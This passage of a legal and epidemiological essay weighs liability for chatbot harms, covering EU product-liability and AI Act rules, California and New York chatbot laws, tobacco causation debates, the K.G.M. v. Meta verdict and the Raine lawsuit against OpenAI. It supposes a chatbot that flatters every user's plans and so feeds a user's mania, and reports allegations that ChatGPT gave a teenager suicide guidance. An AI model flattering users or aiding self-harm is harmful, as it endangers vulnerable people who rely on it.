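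Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) surveys rulings for and against applying product liability to software. In 2019 a federal court in New Jersey refused to apply it to a tool that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial, because the tool provided information and recommendations. In 2022 a Florida court applied product liability to the Lyft app, which allegedly distracted drivers by encouraging them to keep checking it. Courts usually distinguish a program's content, which they tend to protect as ideas or speech, from its functions, which can be defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew this distinction in a case against Character.AI, allowing product claims about defects in the app to proceed but not claims about the ideas expressed in it.

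The distinction is hard to apply to Ruth's chatbot. Its praise for her business plan is content, but the praise comes from a tendency the company trained into the chatbot before she used it. If the chatbot praises every plan users present, the fault seems to lie in the design. The company can reply that the tendency harmed Ruth only through the words it produced, so a court can't penalise the tendency without also penalising the words. The argument for treating the tendency as a design defect seems stronger, especially when the company can reduce it without banning any opinion. If the courts disagree, Ruth could still sue for negligence.

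### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) settles part of this dispute by defining software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and allows compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Ruth's diagnosed mania would qualify, but ordinary distress would not. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. If a company substantially modifies a chatbot through an update after that date, the updated version falls under the directive.

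Information is still not a product. The EU's highest court held that a reader injured by following inaccurate health advice in an Austrian newspaper could not bring a product claim over the advice, because only the printed paper was a product. According to a Verfassungsblog article, it is uncertain whether a chatbot's answers count as information or as part of how the software works, and national courts will probably disagree.

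Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group it is intended for. A companion app marketed to lonely people must therefore be safe for them. Nobody markets a general chatbot specifically to people with bipolar disorder, so Ruth would do better to rely on foreseeable use. The existence of a safer rival product does not by itself prove a defect, although it may show what users can reasonably expect.

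Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This can be very difficult with complex software, so courts must sometimes presume part of what claimants would otherwise have to prove.

| What the court must presume | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction causes the damage |
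| A causal link | The claimant has proved a defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what remains to be proved is likely |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It would dispute whether mania is a typical result of excessive flattery, and there is still too little published evidence to settle that. The presumption in the last row looks more useful to Ruth because she can't examine how the model works, but she would still need to show that a causal link was likely. Her sleep records and chat log would matter as much here as in California.

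A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. As in American law, an illness is not fault, but someone who ignores a clear warning while they are well might be at fault. The company can't reduce what it owes Ruth even if someone else, such as a careless doctor, also contributed.

Member states must pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would have to interpret existing law to match the directive as far as possible. Where that was impossible, a claimant might have to seek compensation from the state. Anyone bringing an early claim should check whether the relevant country's law is in force.

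### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- The system exploits it.
- The aim or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
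- This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Bipolar disorder can count as a disability, since the term includes long-term mental impairments. A recent bereavement or a period of loneliness would be harder to include. The company need not have intended harm, because the effect on behaviour is enough.

The hardest part of Ruth's case is showing that the chatbot "exploits" her illness, because a chatbot that flatters every user may harm her more than others without exploiting it. The argument would be stronger against a system that had learned that manic users stay online longer when it encourages them, and then encouraged them. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but the fine does not go to the victim.

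### Laws on companion chatbots

Some American states have passed laws that set duties for chatbot companies rather than leaving courts to work them out. The California Legislature's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law could therefore cover a general chatbot that people confide in, even if its maker thinks of it as a work tool.

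Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also say that the chatbot is artificial and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in danger or if operators get better at noticing them.

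People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The statute adds to existing duties without replacing them, so a company that follows it can still be liable for a defective design.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists New York's S-3008C and California's law among the first chatbot laws. New York also requires a protocol for suicidal users. Operators there must remind users of any age, at least every three hours in a long session, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

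Neither law requires a protocol for mania or psychosis. Ruth is an adult, so she would have had no right to a break reminder in California. She already knew that the chatbot was not a person, and in New York she would have been reminded of this at intervals through the night.

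## Tobacco and the argument from the smoker's own constitution

Tobacco companies spent decades arguing that the cause of a smoker's illness lay in the smoker. At first they claimed that some people are born prone to both smoking and lung cancer. Later, in court, they argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. A chatbot company could similarly argue that Ruth's bipolar disorder might explain both her late nights and her mania, and that she could have gone to bed in the first week.

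### Fisher's hypothesis

By the mid-1950s, several studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, thought doctors were too quick to conclude that smoking caused the disease. In letters to the British Medical Journal, published as *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he offered two other explanations. Early, unnoticed cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or the same genes might influence both smoking and cancer. The second idea became known as the constitutional hypothesis.

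Fisher supported this argument with studies of twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in some habit, genes probably influence it. In the German data that Fisher presented in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), just under a quarter of identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with about half of fraternal pairs. A critic replied that identical twins may be more alike because they copy each other. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth. Four of these pairs differed in their smoking, compared with five of 26 pairs who grew up together.

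He also pointed to oddities in the data. Lung cancer patients were less likely than other people to say they inhaled, and lung cancer was rising faster in men even though smoking had increased more among women.

Fisher smoked a pipe, and the tobacco manufacturers paid him as a consultant, but his argument deserved an answer. He claimed only that researchers had not yet ruled out other explanations. The twin data were good evidence that genes influence smoking, but he had not shown that these genes also cause lung cancer, or that their effect was large enough to matter.

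### Cornfield's inequality

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2009, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out how strong a hidden trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the trait multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by k. If p₁ is the share of smokers with the trait and p₀ the share of non-smokers with it, then:

relative risk = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

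As k grows, this ratio gets closer to p₁ ÷ p₀ but never passes it. The hidden trait can therefore explain the whole association only if:

p₁ ÷ p₀ ≥ relative risk

The trait must also multiply the risk by at least as much as smoking appears to. A trait that multiplies the risk by k would produce a relative risk of only k, even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did.

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so for the trait to explain the difference, it had to be at least nine times as common among smokers. The table shows what that requires.

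| Non-smokers with the trait | Smokers with the trait | How much the trait must multiply the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | About 21 times |
| 5% | 60% | About 54 times |
| 5% | 50% | About 161 times |
| 10% | 80% | No multiple is enough |
| 20% | 100% | No multiple is enough |

A more ordinary gene would explain little of smokers' extra risk of lung cancer. If 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would have only 1.6 times the risk of non-smokers. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports a relative risk of about 60 for the heaviest smokers. To explain that, the trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

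A later study matched 36,975 heavy smokers with men who had never smoked regularly, on age, education, drinking, sleep, past illness and much else. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that exactly one man died of lung cancer in 122 of these pairs, the smoker in 110 and the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of 9.17. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, note that the true ratio could be as low as about five, allowing for chance, so the trait would still have to be about five times as common among smokers to explain the association. They also report that geneticists eventually found a gene of the kind Fisher had proposed, which affects both smoking and lung cancer. Among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of the risky variant have about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with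 none. That effect is much too weak to explain the association.

The inequality gives the minimum strength a hidden trait must have, but it can't rule out that such a trait exists. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had been able to suggest one. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, give more weight to the rise in lung cancer over a few decades, which was far too fast for a change in human genes. Fisher had replied in 1957 that he never expected genes to explain the rise. But then something new must have caused it, and cigarettes were the obvious candidate. His comparison of men and women also overlooked how long lung cancer takes to develop. Women had taken up smoking later than men, and their death rates also climbed later.

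The most direct test compares pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smokes. Researchers published such a study in 1996 and found more lung cancer among the twins who smoked.

### Testing the claim that prior illness explains everything

Suppose a study finds that heavy chatbot users have three times as many episodes of psychosis or mania as other people, and the company replies that these users were already ill. By Cornfield's inequality, prior illness can explain the whole difference only if it is at least three times as common among heavy users as among the others. If psychiatric histories are equally common in both groups, they explain none of the difference, even if only people with such a history ever have episodes.

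The company could pass this test more easily than Fisher could, because psychiatric history is a very strong predictor of psychosis and mania. In the invented figures from earlier, vulnerable people had 100 times the risk of sturdy people even without a chatbot. If 2% of the comparison group and 8% of heavy users were vulnerable, a harmless chatbot would appear to triple the risk. Such a difference between the groups seems quite possible, since people who are ill, lonely or awake at night have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

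Nobody in 1959 could look for Fisher's gene, but researchers can measure psychiatric history. If vulnerable heavy users still have three times as many episodes as vulnerable people who don't use chatbots, the share of vulnerable people in each group can't explain the difference. The company would have to propose another explanation, such as more severe illness among the users, and researchers could test that the same way.

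The inequality is least helpful when the illness begins before the heavy use. In the earlier example of a harmless chatbot that manic people used heavily, heavy users were more than eight times as likely to be manic. The hidden trait is mania itself, so it passes the test because its ratio is the same one it has to match. Only records of when the mania and the heavy use began could show that the mania came first.

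Zhang and Small show why even a threefold risk should be treated with caution. A 1987 study found that pregnant women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine were 2.3 times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight. The estimate was so uncertain that a hidden difference raising these women's risk by a tenth could have meant the study was no longer evidence of an effect. A later trial randomly assigned pregnant coffee drinkers to keep drinking their usual coffee or switch to decaffeinated, and found no difference in birth weight.

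In the other example, even a large difference was misleading. The chemist Linus Pauling and a colleague reported in 1976 that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with about 50 for similar patients who did not. But they had not matched the patients on how advanced the disease was, and randomised trials later found no benefit. A chatbot study that recorded users' diagnoses but not how ill they were at the start could mislead in the same way.

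### Research the industry paid for

Fisher's hypothesis implied that something about smokers, not their cigarettes, made them ill. Cigarette companies had an interest in finding out what that might be and funded research on stress and personality.

The endocrinologist Hans Selye popularised the idea of stress. Petticrew and Lee (2011), in *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"*, found from internal documents that the tobacco industry had funded him extensively. The industry also used his research in court to argue that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer. Petticrew told NPR that industry lawyers had agreed the wording of Selye's papers and suggested topics for him to comment on (WNIN, 2014). According to The Rheumatologist, Selye also recommended smoking as a diversion from stress, which would make cigarettes part of the remedy for a disease caused by stress.

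Researchers with industry ties made a similar argument about psychiatric patients. As *Cigarette Smoking and Schizophrenia* recounts, in the 1950s they studied supposedly low rates of cancer among smokers with schizophrenia. Many of the figures gave cancer deaths as a share of all deaths, which makes cancer look rarer among people who often die of other causes. From the 1980s, the industry promoted the idea that people with schizophrenia smoke to treat their own symptoms. People with psychiatric disorders buy up to 44% of the cigarettes sold in the United States, which makes them important customers.

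The most extreme results came from Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, and Ronald Grossarth-Maticek, a social scientist in Germany. *Personality and fatal diseases* (Pelosi, 2019) traces the history of their work. In one of Grossarth-Maticek's studies, about a third of 1,353 people in a Yugoslav town scored 10 or 11 out of 11 on a questionnaire about suppressing emotion. Over the next decade, all 38 deaths from lung cancer occurred in that third, along with 120 of the 128 deaths from other cancers. When they combined this study with others from Heidelberg, people with a "cancer-prone" personality were 121 times as likely to die of cancer as people with a healthy one. They also reported that a short pamphlet on living more independently, with up to five hours of discussion, cut cancer deaths over 13 years from 128 in 600 people to 27 in 600.

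A relative risk of 121 is large enough for the constitutional hypothesis, which requires a hidden trait that multiplies the risk at least ninefold. Pelosi cites a review of 50 estimates of how stress and similar factors affect deaths from cancer. About half showed no effect, and most of the rest showed the risk multiplied by 1.5 to 2.5, which is too little to explain a ninefold difference even if every smoker has the trait. The five estimates far above this range, from 24 to 74, all came from Grossarth-Maticek's research, some of it with Eysenck.

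In 1980, Frank Colby of the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds advised against any involvement with Grossarth-Maticek, but the German tobacco industry's association funded him anyway. In 1983, the head of the association's scientific committee told colleagues that some of the data "appeared to be fudged", yet the next year he obtained another 50,000 marks for the research team. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds itself later helped pay for the work with Eysenck. Other scientists followed more than 5,000 Heidelberg residents for ten years, using revised versions of the questionnaires, and found that none of the personality types predicted cancer.

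In 2019 a committee at King's College London, where Eysenck had worked, concluded that 26 of the pair's joint papers were "unsafe". The committee had no access to the original data, so it relied on published criticism of how the researchers had collected them and on reported effects too large to be compatible with modern clinical science. One of the 26 papers was a study of the diathesis-stress theory of disease, but the model doesn't depend on that paper, and psychiatrists were using it long before. In October 2025 the university added that any other publication relying on the same data is also unsafe. By then journals had retracted more than 20 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Number of unsafe publications by psychologist Hans Eysenck could be high* (2025).

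Industry funding matters for moral blame, although it doesn't make a claim false, and Cornfield's reply to Fisher would have been just as good if nobody had paid Fisher. A company deserves credit for funding research on its customers' vulnerabilities in order to protect them. A company that keeps paying for results its own advisers distrust, because those results are useful in court, deserves more blame than one that made an honest mistake.

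### The smoker's choice in court

As the scientific argument weakened, the companies relied more on the argument that smokers chose to smoke. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, when she was 16, and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her husband had urged her to stop, but she kept smoking, sometimes in secret, even after cancer surgery. In Cipollone v. Liggett, her lawyers argued that she was addicted. The companies described her as an intelligent woman who knew the risks and enjoyed smoking.

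In June 1988, a federal jury in New Jersey found that the cigarette maker Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when warning labels became compulsory, and that its advertising had made false promises about safety. But the jury put 80% of the responsibility on Mrs. Cipollone, for voluntarily and unreasonably facing a known danger. Under New Jersey's comparative fault rule, a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing on a failure-to-warn claim, so her estate received no money. Her husband won $400,000 for his own losses from the false promises, the first jury award against a tobacco company over a smoker's death. An appeals court overturned the award in 1990. Two years later the US Supreme Court allowed some of the claims to continue, but the family dropped the case.

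The 80% is a share of fault, not causation. Mrs. Cipollone's decision to smoke and the company's sale of cigarettes were both necessary for the cancer, and the jury was judging how badly each side had behaved. That judgement depended on the beliefs that she understood the danger and was able to stop.

Internal documents undermined the first belief. The Cipollone lawsuit had made some of them public, and thousands of pages from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson followed in the mid-1990s. They showed that industry lawyers had bypassed a board of outside experts to steer research grants to scientists whose work might help in court, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The Journal of the American Medical Association published several analyses of the documents, including *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*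 (1995). The companies had spent decades telling smokers that scientists were unsure, which made it harder to argue that every smoker had known the danger.

The second belief weakened as the evidence on nicotine grew. In May 1988, a month before the Cipollone verdict, the US Surgeon General concluded that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, but Brown & Williamson's general counsel had called it an addictive drug in a 1963 internal memo.

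Both changes shaped Engle, a Florida class action that began in 1994. The class was defined as Floridians with diseases caused by their addiction to cigarettes. In 1999 a jury found that smoking causes lung cancer and many other diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the companies had sold defective products and concealed the dangers. The next year it awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court threw out that award in 2006 and ruled that the case could not continue as a class action, because issues such as causation and fault differed too much from one smoker to another. But it let class members sue separately and rely on most of the jury's findings about the companies.

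Thousands of smokers and their families brought individual suits that relied on the findings from the earlier class action. Those findings covered the companies' conduct and established that smoking can cause disease, but each plaintiff still had to prove that the smoker had been addicted and that the addiction caused the illness. Juries also continued to assign smokers a share of the fault. In Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds, a jury put 25% on the smoker and set his family's losses at $10.5 million. The Florida Supreme Court decided in 2017 that the company had to pay the full amount, because Florida law does not reduce compensation because the victim was careless when the defendant committed an intentional wrong, and the jury had found that R.J. Reynolds deliberately concealed the dangers of smoking.

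### How far chatbots resemble cigarettes

The argument from choice has a similar weakness in Ruth's case. She did not know that the chatbot tended to flatter its users, and mania impaired her judgement. Nicotine addiction limits choice in a different way, by making it harder to stop, and there is no comparable evidence that chatbots are addictive. Internal documents could matter as much as they did for tobacco if they showed that a company knew its product was harming people like Ruth. But a company could know that many of its users are in crisis without knowing that its product caused the crises, whereas several tobacco companies had good reason to believe that their products caused cancer.

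Cigarettes are also much easier to judge than chatbots. They offer smokers too little benefit to justify the deaths, and no change in how they are made has removed the danger, so the sensible comparison is with not smoking. Chatbots help many people, including some psychiatric patients, judging by the Danish records. Taking a chatbot away could therefore do harm, so a safer chatbot may be a better comparison than no chatbot.

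A cigarette gives much the same smoke to everyone, so epidemiologists could measure exposure by counting cigarettes per day. Two people who each spend three hours a day with the same chatbot may receive very different replies. An update can also change the product overnight, so a finding about one model may not apply to its successor. This variation makes general causation harder to prove, but it also lets a company protect vulnerable users in ways that no cigarette maker could.

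The largest difference is in the evidence. By 1964, researchers had published 29 studies comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people, and seven that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. Nothing similar exists for chatbots and psychosis or mania. National statistics are also less likely to reveal an effect. If half of all men smoke and smoking multiplies their risk of lung cancer by nine, total cases among men rise fivefold. If 1% of adults use chatbots heavily and this triples their risk of mania, total cases rise by only 2%, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary yearly changes.

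Cornfield and his colleagues could also use what smokers told interviewers and what doctors wrote on death certificates. A comparable study of chatbots would need records of which model each person used and how it replied. Companies own most of those records, and outside researchers have so far relied mainly on logs that users choose to share.

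## Lawsuits over social media and chatbots

Social media companies have made an argument like Fisher's to a jury, blaming a troubled childhood instead of a gene. In K.G.M. v. Meta, which went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, a young woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that she would have been unwell even without it. The jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. No jury has yet decided a similar claim about a chatbot, so this verdict is the best guide to how jurors might treat a plaintiff like Ruth.

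### The plaintiff's history

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, though Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) puts her first use of Instagram at 11. She testified that she constantly compared herself with other people, used filters to improve her appearance and ran to the school bathroom to count the likes on her posts. She withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on flaws in their looks that others barely notice. Online bullying upset her, but she kept scrolling because she felt worse away from the apps.

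The companies told the jury about other troubles in her life, which the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) lists. Her father left when she was 3. They alleged that her mother abused her verbally and physically, and that she had been exposed to domestic violence, which she denied witnessing. She had also feared that her sister, who had an eating disorder, would kill herself. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* that Meta suggested her life would have gone much the same way without Instagram. In terms of the threshold formula, Meta was claiming that her vulnerability and the other stresses in her life were enough to reach the threshold by themselves.

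Meta also relied on her treatment records, and said publicly that none of her therapists had identified social media as "the cause" of her problems. Alison Pratt, who had treated her since 2020, testified that she had never diagnosed an addiction to social media but believed social media had contributed to Kaley's anxiety and depression. Both statements can be true, because something can contribute to an illness without being the only cause.

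The records were also weak evidence because Pratt began treating Kaley when she was about 14 and had been using YouTube for some eight years, so Pratt's notes could not show what she was like before she started using it. A court could compare Ruth's mania with the four years she had been well before she opened the chatbot, but Kaley had no such period as a teenager or an adult. If the apps affected her from the age of 6, they may also have helped create some of the vulnerability that Meta later cited in its defence, since early experience is part of a diathesis.

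YouTube's lawyers focused less on Kaley's past than on her exposure. They compared YouTube to television and said she had watched an average of about one minute a day of YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since the feed began in 2020. That is a reasonable argument about how much she watched, but it covers only part of her use. She also blamed autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, and she had been watching YouTube since long before Shorts existed.

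Meta's lawyers got Kaley to agree that Instagram had at times been a "positive outlet". She had posted there when she was sad, and the replies had made her feel better for a while. Her complaint was about design, so the better comparison is with an Instagram that lacked the features she blamed, where she could still have posted about her troubles. The comfort she got from the replies would matter a good deal if the question were whether she would have been better off without Instagram.

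Meta cited Kaley's history to explain her illness. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used the same history to argue that the company had known about children like her. He showed the jury internal Meta research stating that some adolescents are more likely than others to develop problems from unhealthy social media use. The risks it listed included poor self-esteem and a negative body image, both of which Kaley had. Another internal document listed more time spent by children under 13 as a goal, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company had later stopped making time spent a goal and focused on how useful people found its apps.

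### How the case reached a jury

American internet companies have a strong defence against many such claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects them from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects many of their choices about how to present it. Meta, Google and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to rule for them without a trial. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) records that she refused in November. She reasoned that a feature such as infinite scroll, which never lets a user reach the end of a feed, could harm someone whatever the posts contained. At the trial, the jurors were told to ignore the content Kaley had seen.

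Critics doubt that design and content can be separated so neatly. According to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, her lawyers avoided both defences by treating Instagram and YouTube as defective goods, when they are services that convey protected speech. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, warns that the liability threatens the whole industry because thousands of other people have similar claims pending. The objection about speech is serious, and an appeal court will probably have to answer it, but the size of the potential damages is no reason to think the jury was wrong.

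The plaintiff's expert witness, Bagot, concluded that certain design features can cause the kinds of mental harm Kaley described, which was evidence of general causation. Kaley's testimony that the features had harmed her supported specific causation. Google called the causation issues "undeniably complex". Judge Kuhl agreed and said this was why a jury had to resolve them.

The companies also argued that a warning would have made no difference, and Meta noted that Kaley had never read Instagram's terms of service. But her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. The claim therefore did not depend on a distressed child heeding a warning, because a parent could have acted on it. A warning in a chatbot usually reaches only the user, and an adult who is becoming manic may not heed it.

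### What the jury decided

The jurors answered seven questions about each company. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), they answered yes to all of them:

1. Was YouTube negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was its negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did it know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in a foreseeable way?
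4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately of the danger?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has matching questions about Instagram, and Meta lost as well.

None of the questions is about Kaley's childhood. The second refers to "harm" without naming an illness or distinguishing between starting one and making it worse. A juror could answer yes whether they thought Instagram had made a healthy girl ill or had worsened an illness that began at home. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the apps triggered an illness or amplified one.

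The third question is about minors in general, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the companies could have foreseen the effect on a girl with Kaley's history. In a case like Ruth's, the wording of that question could decide the outcome, because it would be much easier to prove that a chatbot is dangerous for people with bipolar disorder than for adults in general.

During the trial, a Meta spokesperson said the jury's only task was to decide whether Kaley's struggles would have existed without Instagram. This is partly right, because California courts do not treat conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway. But "struggles" is too broad. Suppose Kaley would have been mildly anxious without Instagram and was severely anxious with it. She would have struggled either way, but she would not have suffered the same harm without Instagram.

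Judge Kuhl told the jurors that a company whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm is still responsible if something else contributed substantially too. Her wording closely followed California's standard instruction No. 431. The Judicial Council of California also has instructions on worsened conditions (No. 3927) and unusually susceptible plaintiffs (No. 3928), but press coverage of the trial doesn't mention either one, so it is unclear whether the jurors heard them. If they heard only the instruction on causation, they knew that the plaintiff's childhood did not excuse the companies but may not have known how it should affect the damages.

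### What the 70/30 split measures

The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. It divided both sums the same way.

| | Share | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 70% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Google | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

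The percentages compare the two companies with each other. They do not mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's illness, or that her childhood caused none of it. Suppose that her illness will cost her $5 million over her lifetime, and that it would have cost her $2 million without the apps. The apps then added $3 million, and the percentages divide that amount between the companies. The split would be the same if her losses were $3 million with the apps and nothing without them, or $30 million with them and $27 million without, so it does not show how much her past mattered.

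California juries can assign a share of fault to people who are not in court, which could in principle include a parent. The two shares here add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for her parents, or for TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. A parent's share would have measured how badly that parent behaved, not how much a hard childhood contributed to her illness.

Two jurors told reporters that they had reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what Kaley had been through and what kind of job she could now hold. They apparently didn't mention deducting anything for what she would have suffered anyway, though they may have left out a good deal in a brief conversation outside a courtroom. Their reasoning is also odd for the punitive half of the award, since punitive damages should depend on the companies' conduct, not her earnings.

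The punitive award is the part of the verdict closest to moral blame. It required a finding that the companies had consciously disregarded a danger to others, which is worse than carelessness. But the punishment was tiny. Meta's $2.1 million was about 0.001% of its shareholders' equity of about $217 billion, equivalent to $1 for someone with $100,000.

The jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on the damages and the split. A California civil verdict needs nine of twelve votes, so one more dissenter would have left Kaley without an award. Other juries could easily decide similar cases differently.

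### The appeals and the next trials

Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in June 2026. YouTube's lawyers had argued that there was too little evidence for punitive damages, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents Kaley, quotes the judge in *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) as finding enough evidence that Instagram's design was a substantial factor in the harm. She also found substantial evidence that YouTube had put profit ahead of children's safety. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she again rejected the Section 230 defence, because that law does not address a company's own design choices.

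Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Appeal judges normally rely on the trial record instead of hearing the witnesses again. If they reverse the verdict because of Section 230 or the First Amendment, they may not address whether Kaley's childhood was a better explanation for her illness.

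K.G.M. was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Its findings do not bind later juries, so every other plaintiff has to prove negligence again, as well as the effect on their own health. By contrast, the tobacco findings in Engle carried over to later trials in Florida.

So far the companies have avoided a second verdict in the Los Angeles litigation by settling. In July, Snap tentatively settled the next case set for trial (Claims Journal, *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial*, 2026). In the autumn the court began choosing a jury for the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who said social media had caused or contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, and Snap was completing a settlement by early November (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing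 Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026). The terms are confidential, and the settlements are not admissions. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid bad publicity or a strong one to avoid a larger award, so these agreements reveal little about who was right.

The two sides have also disagreed about whether the next juries should hear evidence of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, the subject of a hearing described in Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. There is a good argument for allowing it, because jurors can't judge how much an app harmed a child without knowing how she was already doing and what else was happening to her. But the evidence may also lead jurors to blame a parent for everything or decide that the child was beyond help. California judges can exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially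 outweighs its value. A sensible compromise would admit evidence about when the violence happened and how it affected the child, and leave out details that only make the family look bad.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The state had sued under its consumer protection laws, so the result did not depend on one plaintiff's medical history.

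### The Molly Russell inquest

An English coroner, Andrew Walker, had already considered the role of social media in the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, he heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in the last six months of her life. About 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. He concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. Molly was already depressed, and her age made her vulnerable. He found that the material had probably made her condition worse and contributed more than minimally to her death.

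That is a finding of amplification, because the coroner treated her depression as a reason the posts were dangerous to her rather than as an alternative explanation for her death. His standard of causation was close to California's substantial factor test.

The legal consequences were very different because an inquest establishes who died and how, and English law forbids a coroner from wording a conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability. Walker did not have to find Meta negligent or set damages, and he could consider the posts themselves, which the Los Angeles jurors had to ignore. His conclusion is therefore good evidence that a careful official can find a causal contribution in a vulnerable person's death, but it is not a precedent for making a company pay damages.

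### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him practical guidance on ending his life and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also say OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In an amended complaint, they allege that the company had weakened its rules on such conversations before he died. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

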